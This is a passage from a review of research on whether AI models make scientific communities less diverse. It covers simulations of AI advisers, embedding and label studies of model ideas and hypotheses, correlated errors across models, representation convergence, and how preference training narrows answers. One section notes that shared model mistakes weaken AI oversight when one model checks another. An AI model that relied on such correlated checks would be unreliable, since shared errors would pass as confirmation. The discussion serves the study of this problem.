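A laboratory that changes one thing at a time can get stuck at 0.7, because any single change from there makes the result worse. To reach 0.9, it would have to change the salt and the electrode together. A point like 0.7 is called a local optimum, and Lazer and Friedman's searchers get stuck at such points too.

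Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each representing a research team, that face 20 decisions. AI can advise on ten of these. Each agent has the expertise to change only 5, 10 or 15 decisions without help, depending on the setting. In every round, an agent has a small chance (10% in the main results) of copying the strategy of its most successful contact. Otherwise it either asks the AI system for advice or changes one randomly chosen decision within its expertise. It keeps a change only if its score improves, and a failed attempt still uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often agents asked for advice, from 12.5% to 87.5% of the rounds not spent on copying, and ran every setting 1,000 times.

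They also varied how separable the problem was. In the main results *K* is 9, so each decision's contribution depends on that decision and nine others. The problem splits into two separate parts if, for each contribution, AI can advise on all ten decisions or on none of them. In the most entangled settings, only about six of the ten are of the same kind.

### Uniform, randomised and personalised advice

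Fazelpour and colleagues compared three designs for the AI system, which can advise on ten of an agent's settings. With uniform advice, the system tells every agent to copy the community's current leader on all ten. With randomised advice, it recommends the ten settings of a random agent in the top tenth. With personalised advice, it recommends the one change to these settings that would most improve the score of the agent that asked.

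The table of eight strategies shows how the designs differ. Suppose AI can advise on solvent and salt but not on the electrode. The leading laboratory uses the new version of all three and scores 0.9, while another uses the old versions and scores 0.5. Uniform advice is to adopt the new solvent and salt. With the second laboratory's old electrode, this would lower its score to 0.3, so it rejects the advice and wastes a round. Randomised advice might come from a laboratory that combines the old solvent with the new salt and electrode. Following it would mean changing only the salt, which would lower the score to 0.4. Personalised advice is to change only the solvent, which raises the score to 0.7, the local optimum.

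Over the full range of settings, each design had the following effects compared with a community without AI.

| Advice | Score when the problem is separable | Score when it is entangled | Diversity during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Higher, especially with low or moderate use | No better, and worse with heavy use | Falls by 25% on average |
| Randomised | Higher, even with heavy use if fully separable | No better, and worse with heavy use | Falls |
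| Personalised | Higher, but slightly less so than with randomised advice if fully separable | Higher | Holds steady or rises slightly at low use |

Fazelpour and colleagues measure diversity by the average number of decisions on which two agents differ, added up over the rounds. Nearly every simulated community ends up with a single strategy, with or without AI, so the 25% fall means that communities had less variety or lost it sooner, not that their final results were more alike.

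Uniform advice reduced diversity in two ways. Sometimes it gave such good early results that everyone copied the leader before anyone had found something better. In entangled problems, the advice often didn't fit, and agents spent rounds trying it that they could have used to explore. Agents with little expertise, who could change only 5 of the 20 decisions without help, kept a small gain from uniform advice, while those who could change 15 improved faster at first but often finished behind communities without AI.

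Diversity fell more in separable problems, where uniform advice often raised scores, than in entangled ones, where scores stagnated or fell. A fall in diversity alone therefore doesn't show that AI has harmed a research community. Whether AI has harmed it depends on how separable the problem is and whether the community has reached a better answer.

The result for personalised advice counts against Singer and Garzino Demo's diagnosis. The simulation has only one AI system under every design, yet diversity falls with uniform and randomised advice and can survive with personalised advice. A single system does not have to homogenise a community, so the number of systems matters less than whether everyone gets the same advice. This is still compatible with their main conclusion that developers can avoid homogenisation, and it gives developers a way to do so while still building one best model.

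But personalised advice changes one decision at a time, while uniform advice changes up to ten, so the smaller steps might have explained the difference. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore tested a fourth design, which copies all ten settings from the agent whose settings work best with the asker's other decisions. This did much better than uniform advice, which suggests that the difference came from how well the advice fits the agent.

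The gains from personalised advice also grew when agents concentrated their own exploration on decisions that AI couldn't advise on. In the electrolyte example, a laboratory with a good AI adviser on solvents and salts should spend more of its own time on electrodes.

### What the simulated advisers and scientists know

Personalised advice does well partly because Fazelpour and colleagues give the AI system knowledge that no real adviser has, namely every decision the agent has made and the true effect of every change the system considers. A real laboratory would have to write down much that its staff know only from experience, and the adviser would have to guess what a new solvent will do. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes recommends a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But the agents still recognise bad advice immediately and lose only that round.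 A real laboratory that asks about solvents because it has no solvent chemist may follow bad advice for years.

The AI system that gives uniform advice is also unrealistic, because it has no biases of its own and only passes on whatever the current leader is doing. A real language model might keep suggesting carbonates even when the leading laboratory has moved on to ceramics. The simulation leaves out this sameness, which comes from training, so it can't help decide between explanations for why different companies' models are alike. It also never gives the community several AI systems at once. Randomised advice is the closest it comes, and that helped only when the problem was separable. Trials with real mixtures of models test the effect of several systems more directly.

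All of these models can refute claims that something must happen. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, for example, shows that a more accurate tool doesn't always improve a community's decisions. The models also suggest which conditions to look for, such as separable problems or independent errors, but they don't show how often those conditions occur or how real AI models behave. Rosenstock and colleagues make the same point about Zollman's work. They think the effect it describes might occur in real communities, but they became less confident that it regularly does after seeing how much the result depended on the model's settings.

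*Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) points out that models of this kind also assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how good each approach is. The NK landscape has only one score for each strategy. An electrochemist and a fire-safety engineer would score the same recipe differently, and might both be right. Messeri and Crockett's monoculture of knowers is a loss of that kind of difference, so it can't occur in a simulation where everyone already agrees on what counts as better.

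## Whether different models propose the same ideas

Using models from different companies adds some variety to the answers to an open question, but less than one might expect from companies that work separately. This suggests that uniformity doesn't come only from everyone using the same model. It is harder to say how much of the remaining similarity is in the ideas themselves.

### Time is a river

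In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. They plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map. The answers formed two visible groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the map was misleading. When they repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and twelve topics, a flat map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the answers. They therefore had a language model record what each answer about time compared it to, for 750 new answers and 2,150 that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One comparison dominated, and many others appeared rarely. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of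 the old answers, less often than thieves, which appeared in 4.5%.

Output dominated by one idea is hardly more varied than output dominated by two. But the rare metaphors show that models can produce alternatives without retraining, so a different prompt might elicit more of them. Time is also an unusually favourable example for showing sameness, because it was the least varied of the twelve topics within single models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of people might favour the same metaphor, but neither team has a usable human comparison.

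Jiang and colleagues also tested whether they could tell the models apart. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, which is the result to expect if the choice of model made no difference. The average was about eight, so the models overlapped but were far from interchangeable. Two models returned the same nine-word motto, but both belonged to the Qwen family, so the match is little evidence about models from different companies.

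### Seven models and 102 people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave creativity tests to 22 models and, for comparison, to 102 people recruited online. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork, another for a chain of associated words, and a third for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they kept seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity.

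Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's were. The table gives the average distance (1 minus semantic similarity) between two respondents' answers.

| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Some of the gap between models and people in the first row came from the form of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which narrowed the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576, but they were still much more alike than the people.

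Wenger and Kenett also compared five versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, on a larger set of objects. The average distance between two Llama versions was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between models from different developers. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, and Wenger and Kenett see a slight difference in the spread of the scores. Still, on this measure, replacing one Llama with another would have given a laboratory about as much variety as switching to another company's model.

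### New hypotheses from the same paper

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report an experiment much closer to research than listing uses for a fork. They call it the hypothesis hivemind. They used three models each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 50 papers from a 2025 conference track on AI in materials science and 52 papers that *PLOS Biology* published between April and June 2026.

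Bisht and colleagues had each model read the full text of a paper and propose a new hypothesis to extend the work, ten separate times per paper. For comparison, the models also read a summary of each paper's experiments and tried to work out the hypothesis behind them. This second task has a right answer, so the models should agree on it. In all, Bisht and colleagues collected 24,480 hypotheses and measured their semantic similarity with the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

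| Hypotheses compared | Similarity in materials science | Similarity in biology |
|---|---|---|
| New, same paper, one model asked repeatedly | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New, same paper, two models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| New, same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Recovered, same paper, models from different companies | 0.77 | 0.81 |

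Changing models lowers the similarity, but most of the drop comes from switching to another model by the same company. Switching to a different company's model lowers it by only another 0.02 in both fields. This fits the result for the Llama models, and it gives some reason to doubt that competition between companies will produce diversity by itself.

The last two rows give a rough scale for the others. In materials science, hypotheses about different papers have a similarity of 0.39, while attempts to recover the same known hypothesis reach 0.77. New hypotheses from different companies' models about the same paper score 0.64, about two thirds of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. In biology they are about three quarters of the way. So even when models were free to propose anything, their hypotheses were closer in similarity to attempts at the same answer than to hypotheses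 about different papers, though sharing a paper would make any set of hypotheses more similar.

Bisht and colleagues also compared the Vendi scores of ten hypotheses from one model with those of ten hypotheses from ten models, all about the same paper. Using ten models instead of one raised the score only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology. Bisht and colleagues conclude that a research community gains only limited diversity by consulting several AI systems.

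These Vendi scores are calculated from the similarities between items, so a score between three and four doesn't mean that ten models had three or four ideas. Ten items with a similarity of 0.64 between every pair score 3.8, however different the ideas behind them are, and at 0.72 they score 3.1. The scores in materials science are close to these values, so they add little information beyond the average similarities. If the baseline of about 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas also held for hypotheses about a paper, ten models could score 3.6 without repeating each other at all.

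Whether it holds is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues used ordinary chatbot requests. Hypotheses about one paper might be more alike than responses to those requests, because they reuse the paper's technical terms, or less alike, because they are more specific. The small gain from using ten models could mean that the models repeat each other, or that the score had little room to rise. To find out which, someone would have to sort the hypotheses by idea, or ask scientists to propose extensions of the same papers. Scientists might converge too. If a paper ends with a list of next steps, both people and models may choose from it.

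Answer length is unlikely to explain the similarity between models from different companies. Models that wrote longer hypotheses repeated themselves more by this measure, with a correlation of 0.74 in materials science and 0.68 in biology. But length was only weakly correlated with a model's similarity to the other models (0.32 and 0.27).

Bisht and colleagues also use battery electrolytes as an example. They worry that models from every company would recommend the same well-studied families of solid electrolytes, such as LLZO and NASICON, and that laboratories would then spend their money on those. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test it by asking the models, and a similarity score between two hypotheses would not show whether both named the same family.

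### What kind of gap, what kind of method

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) makes its main comparison without embeddings. The study began with 11,683 published papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. Each paper therefore yielded one human idea and nine model ideas from roughly the same starting point.

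Another language model gave every idea two labels, one of seven for the gap that motivates the study and one of seven for the method. The gap labels include a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, and a disconnect between separate lines of work that a study could bridge. The method labels include formal derivation, building a tool, and synthesis, which combines or unifies existing approaches.

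Suppose the earlier works are six papers on electrolytes. One researcher might ask why a promising ceramic cracks, and another might find a better way to measure conductivity. A proposal to unify the six papers' methods in one framework would count as synthesis, which the models were far more likely to propose than published authors were.

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that bridge separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
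| Ideas whose method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Effective number of gaps, out of seven | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of seven | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

The effective numbers are the entropies that Chen and colleagues report, converted into the same unit as a Vendi score. A source that used all seven labels equally often would score seven.

All nine models tend to propose bridges, although they come from five families: Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. If a community used all nine, about half or more of its ideas would still be bridges. Two ideas drawn at random from different models are both bridges at least 22% of the time, compared with 1.5% for two published papers. The ideas were not necessarily vague. The labelling model rated those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as less formulaic and slightly more specific than the human ones.

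The prompt may have caused part of this. Chen and colleagues asked the models to identify research gaps across the papers they received, which encourages connecting those papers. The human authors had no such instruction. They also knew far more than a handful of abstracts, and their ideas had survived experiments and peer review. A project that began as an attempt to connect two methods may have ended as an explanation of why one of them fails, and the comparison included only the final version. Chen and colleagues therefore show a difference between published work and one-shot proposals, which is probably larger than the difference between people's and models' first ideas.

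The labels are also broad. Two bridging ideas can concern entirely different materials, so nine models that all tend to propose bridging ideas could still give a laboratory nine different things to test. The labelling model, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the nine compared, although its labels agreed well with the judgement of two of the study's authors on a sample of 150 papers.

### Similar content in different words

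Most of the other evidence relies on embeddings of whole answers, so its reliability depends on how well embeddings match people's judgments of similarity. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from Jiang's collection. The embedding scores correlated at only 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the two answers sentence by sentence. The embedding scores were also almost unrelated to their ratings of similarity in form.

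Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended questions, using 25 measures. Their index is based on the average distances between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between answers picked at random from all models and questions.

N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model)

N is 1 if changing models makes no difference, and 0 if two models' answers to the same question are as far apart as random answers. With embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between different models' answers to the same question, and 0.101 between answers to the same question from a single model. N is therefore (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91, the highest value of any measure. It was 0.81 for sentence matching, and 0.34 and 0.51 for two measures of shared wording. The models differed most in how they open and close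 an answer, where N was about 0.1.

Different models therefore seem to say similar things in different words. But the value for embeddings exaggerates the similarity, because the random pairs used for comparison mostly answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this same easy baseline. Answers from two models were still 1.7 times as far apart as two answers from one model.

Results depend on the instructions as well as the measure. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 81 design problems with 25 different prompts, many based on established techniques such as brainstorming. The wording of the problem and the choice of prompt both affected how original the ideas were, but Carichon and colleagues still found persistent sameness across the models. A comparison that uses one plain prompt probably overstates the sameness that skilled users would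 encounter, though better prompts don't seem to remove it.

### Whether newer models are more alike

These comparisons cover models released over about two years. Wenger and Kenett tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and others of that generation, and the models that Jiang and colleagues name are only slightly newer. The comparisons from 2026 include stronger models. The experiment on hypotheses included GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and the study of research ideas included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the comparisons includes the models that the leading companies released in September 2026.

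There is little agreement about whether models are becoming more alike. Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared the variety of factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced less varied claims than a basic web search, but newer models tended to produce more varied claims than older ones. That is an improvement within single models, but it doesn't show that models are becoming less alike, because they may all be adding the same claims.

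Qiu and colleagues cite a study by Nirav Patel, Emily Wenger and others in which the embedding distances between models shrank from 2023 to 2026. Qiu and colleagues find the same in their own data, where the distance fell by 10.0% between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models grew by 9.6%. Models may increasingly agree on the general topic of an answer while differing more in the details. Over the same period, single models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly.

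That reading is based on five families of open-weight models, with one release per family each year. Qiu and colleagues could not hold size and design constant, so they treat the trends as descriptive. Their results for single models also seem to conflict with those of Wright and colleagues, although one study measured the variety of claims and the other the variety of sentences. The older measure, similarity between repeated answers, has changed little. It averaged 0.805 for the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported.

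### Where the similarity could come from

These comparisons all look at finished models, so they can show that models are similar, but not why. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shared training data or training on text written by other models, but they leave the question open. Bisht and colleagues suspect preference optimisation. Their results are compatible with that, but they had no versions of the same models without it for comparison. Only experiments on the stages of training can test the idea.

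Good models may agree because they are right. This could explain some of the agreement on hypotheses, because if a biology paper leaves one obvious gap, capable models should propose to fill it, as should capable biologists. It can't explain the agreement on metaphors, since no metaphor for time is the correct one. Bisht and colleagues did not test whether the popular hypotheses were better than the rare ones, which would take months of laboratory work. Testing models on questions with known answers is quicker and shows whether they also agree when they are wrong.

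## Whether capable models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of why models are alike than shared right answers, because there are usually several ways to be wrong and the truth doesn't explain why two models would make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that if a laboratory checks one model's answer with a second model, a shared mistake looks just like confirmation.

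### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two models take a multiple-choice exam about electrolytes, with four options per question, and each gets 75% right. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the questions and both wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. If the three wrong options were equally likely, the models would choose the same one in a third of the cases where both were wrong, or on 2.08% of the questions. They would give the same answer on 58.3% of the questions by chance.

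If they actually agree on 75%, their agreement beyond chance is the observed excess divided by the largest possible excess:

(0.75 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583) = 0.4

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The correction is larger for more accurate models. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate agree on about 90% of questions, so raw agreement of 90% would not be evidence that they are similar.

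*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this score called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It counts the probability a model gives to every option, not only its top choice. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would match if each drew an answer according to its probabilities. So the score can rise when two models become more confident in the same answers, even if their top choices stay the same.

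### How often wrong answers coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards. HELM's questions had four options, and most of Hugging Face's had ten.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
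| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Effect of a shared company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | No data | +7.6 points |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

A regression estimated each effect while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, models of similar size also agreed more. In both datasets, two models of average accuracy from different companies still chose the same wrong answer about 27 percentage points more often than chance, so most of the excess agreement remains when a laboratory switches to another company's model. The effect of architecture may partly come from pretraining, because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted from other developers' base models.

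Models from different companies are not necessarily different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Accuracy is the most informative factor here, because more accurate models made the same mistakes more often, and convergence on the truth does not by itself explain shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found the same trend: the more accurate the models were, the higher their CAPA scores. Greater confidence can't be the whole reason, because the trend also appears in Kim's measure, which doesn't take confidence into account. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither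 covers the models that scientists have started using since.

Studies that correlate the sizes of errors need to be read with more caution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on the same 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Kim's third dataset has a similar problem. Its errors are the differences between 20 models' ratings of job applicants and human ratings, so a careless human rating would look like an error shared by all the models.

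### Hard questions and tempting answers

Even the simple chance correction can mislead. Suppose both models always get the easy half of the electrolyte exam right, and each independently gets half of the rest right. Each still scores 75%. Both are now right on 62.5% of the questions and both wrong on 12.5%, so they agree on 66.7% of the exam and their agreement beyond chance is 0.2. Variation in difficulty alone has produced a figure half as large as the 0.4 in the first example.

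Kim's measure avoids this problem because it leaves out questions that either model gets right. But it assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive. If models choose one wrong option in three quarters of their errors and the other two in an eighth each, two independent models will give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is almost exactly the Helm result. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, since two models that both give the true answer then count as sharing an error. Tempting options could even explain part of the trend with accuracy, if the questions that good models get wrong are the ones with the most plausible wrong answers. They don't easily explain why models from the same company agree more than others, because all the models answered the same questions.

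Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with this objection in mind. Garg had also worked on Kim's study. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and the difficulty of each question and answer option. They then measured how much agreement these estimates didn't explain. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

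However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false claim about ceramics, this method would count it as a tempting option, not a shared error. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed barely correlated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence, and they conclude that the Helm data can't be used to determine whether its models share errors beyond what difficulty explains.

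Goel and colleagues had also checked difficulty, and found that similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions and slightly higher on the hardest. But they too judged difficulty by how many models answered correctly, and did not account for tempting wrong options. A better check would compare the models with people who took the same exam without AI. If people choose the same wrong option, the question is probably misleading, but if only the models choose it, they probably share a blind spot. None of these three studies made that comparison.

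### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The most ambitious claim that models agree because they are right is about their internal representations of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption come from the same world, so models that learn well from either should come to represent that world in the same way.

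Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models may develop similar internal representations. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a model that learns more tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger models can also represent more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best one. If this is right, developers who want very capable models may have trouble keeping them different.

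To test the idea, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

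*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Scores that compare the whole arrangement of items tend to rise with the number of dimensions, even when the data are random. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

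Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeating the analysis, and counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common score of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Models therefore seem to be converging on which things are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement. Gröger and colleagues see this as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it.

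The agreement on neighbours is also coarser than it looks. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour might be any vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest images and captions fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. That is still far above chance, but it suggests that the models share broad categories and not the finer distinctions within them. More detailed captions and stronger language models did not close the gap, and overlap stopped increasing with recent language models.

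For pairs of models that learned from the same kind of data, by contrast, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. This makes it less likely that a laboratory will get variety by using several language models. The models are most alike when they learn from the same kind of data, which suggests that the data causes the similarity. If reality caused it, vision and language models should come to share fine distinctions as well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that measures based on correlation can't establish what a representation is about. A language model might represent electrolytes, or it might represent what people usually write about them.

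Similar representations are only indirect evidence about whether models make the same mistakes. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which models behaved alike even though their internal representations differed.

### Shared text or shared method

Unless tempting options and faulty answer keys account for all the errors that models share, the models can't be agreeing only because they converge on the truth. The remaining explanations are shared training data and similar training methods. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four families of language models made similar misjudgements about the features of 300 writing systems, and attributes this to the web text they all learn from. But companies also train their models in similar ways, so the result fits either explanation.

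A small experiment shows how a shared record could give separately trained models the same false belief. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained tiny models on collections in which half of the answers were wrong. The models preferred the right answer to a wrong one only 47% of the time when all the wrong answers followed a single false rule, but 90% of the time when the wrong answers followed ten different rules. The right answer's share of the total probability did not rise, so it seems to have won these comparisons because the wrong answers split the rest. If papers on electrolytes make scattered mistakes, models will probably prefer the truth to each of them, but if the papers consistently repeat one mistake, models that learn from different papers could all adopt it.

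Few studies compare different architectures. Goel and colleagues measured how similar each of two Falcon models was to two transformers from other companies. One Falcon model was a standard transformer, and the other was built on Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

| CAPA similarity to | Falcon transformer | Falcon Mamba |
|---|---|---|
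| Llama, base model | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, base model | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.173 | 0.067 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.158 | 0.058 |

The two Falcon models had a similarity score of 0.062 as base models and 0.111 after instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues infer that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Their figures are also consistent with the opposite view, since in every row the Mamba model is less than half as similar to the outside model as the Falcon transformer is. The comparison can't show which view is right, because it includes only one model of each design and their training may have differed.

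In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) controlled the training text much more tightly, training transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, any two models' probabilities for words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. This suggests that architecture matters little when the text is identical. But these probabilities depend heavily on how common the words and phrases are, so two models could match closely on this measure and still make different mistakes in an exam. The models were also far smaller than those scientists use.

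Michaelov and colleagues found similar stages of learning in models trained on a different text collection, but both collections contain a lot of English web text. To tell whether shared text or shared method explains why models make the same mistakes, researchers would need to train capable models on separate documents and compare their wrong answers, which none of these studies did.

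## Experiments that trace sameness through training

Training capable models on separate documents is expensive, so most experiments on the causes of sameness instead test when in training a single model's answers narrow. Researchers compare one model at several points in its training, or retrain it with a single change. The results mostly concern diversity within one model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence of why two companies' models are alike. But they can help developers choose a remedy. If post-training narrows the answers, developers can keep their base models and change the cheaper stages that follow, but they may need new base models if the narrowing happens in pretraining.

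### The evidence against post-training

Many researchers blame preference optimisation for sameness. Bisht and colleagues argue that it is the wrong training for a model that should propose hypotheses, because the raters share the consensus already in the scientific literature. They cite an early experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023).

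Kirk's team trained a version of LLaMA, Meta's early open model, to summarise Reddit posts. They first tuned it on example summaries, then optimised it against a reward model, a second model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons to predict which of two summaries people prefer. For each of 500 inputs, they generated 16 summaries with the model before this second step and 16 after it. The optimised model's summaries of the same input were substantially less varied. On some measures, its summaries of different inputs were also more alike, so it seems to have acquired patterns that it applied to every text. But it performed better on unfamiliar material, such as news articles.

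The summaries are weak evidence about ideas, because 16 good summaries of one post should have much the same content. Kirk and colleagues also compared the optimised model with an instruction-tuned one, so their comparison doesn't show whether instruction tuning had already narrowed the answers.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares finished models with base models on tasks that reward unpredictability, such as generating random numbers or playing rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a favourite move. These tasks have a clear standard for how varied the answers should be, so they don't need a similarity score. The base models consistently did better on them, and also did better at creative writing.

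Finished models can repeat one answer even when they should vary it. In one test in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model was supposed to answer "5" in 70% of cases and "4" in the rest. It answered "5" in all 200 attempts, even at a temperature of 1.

Comparing a base model with the finished model can't show what each training step in between does, and the steps may have different effects. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that instruction tuning and reward-based training differ in how they affect the spread of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its complete answers.

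### How a taste for the familiar could narrow answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the narrowing to the people who rate the answers. People find familiar text easier to read and may prefer it even when it is no better, which the team calls typicality bias. They tested for it on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful than its pair if it was more probable under a base model. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since one correct answer can be clearer than another.

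In their formal model, the reward for an answer *y* is its true quality *q* plus a bonus for typicality. The base model's probability for the answer, *p*, measures how typical it is, and α is the weight of the bonus:

r(y) = q(y) + α ln p(y)

Preference optimisation maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best compromise multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting the reward gives

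new probability ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When all the answers are equally good, only the power γ matters, and it has the same effect as a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose a base model proposes carbonate, ether and nitrile solvents 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, that all three are equally good, and that β is 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used.

| Weight of typicality (α) | Power (γ) | Carbonate | Ether | Nitrile | Chance that two answers differ |
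|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 6% |

A small bias has a large effect here because the penalty that restrains it is also small. The bias makes even good unusual ideas less likely. A nitrile's quality has to be 0.09 higher than a carbonate's to make it equally likely without the bias, and 0.45 higher with α at 0.2.

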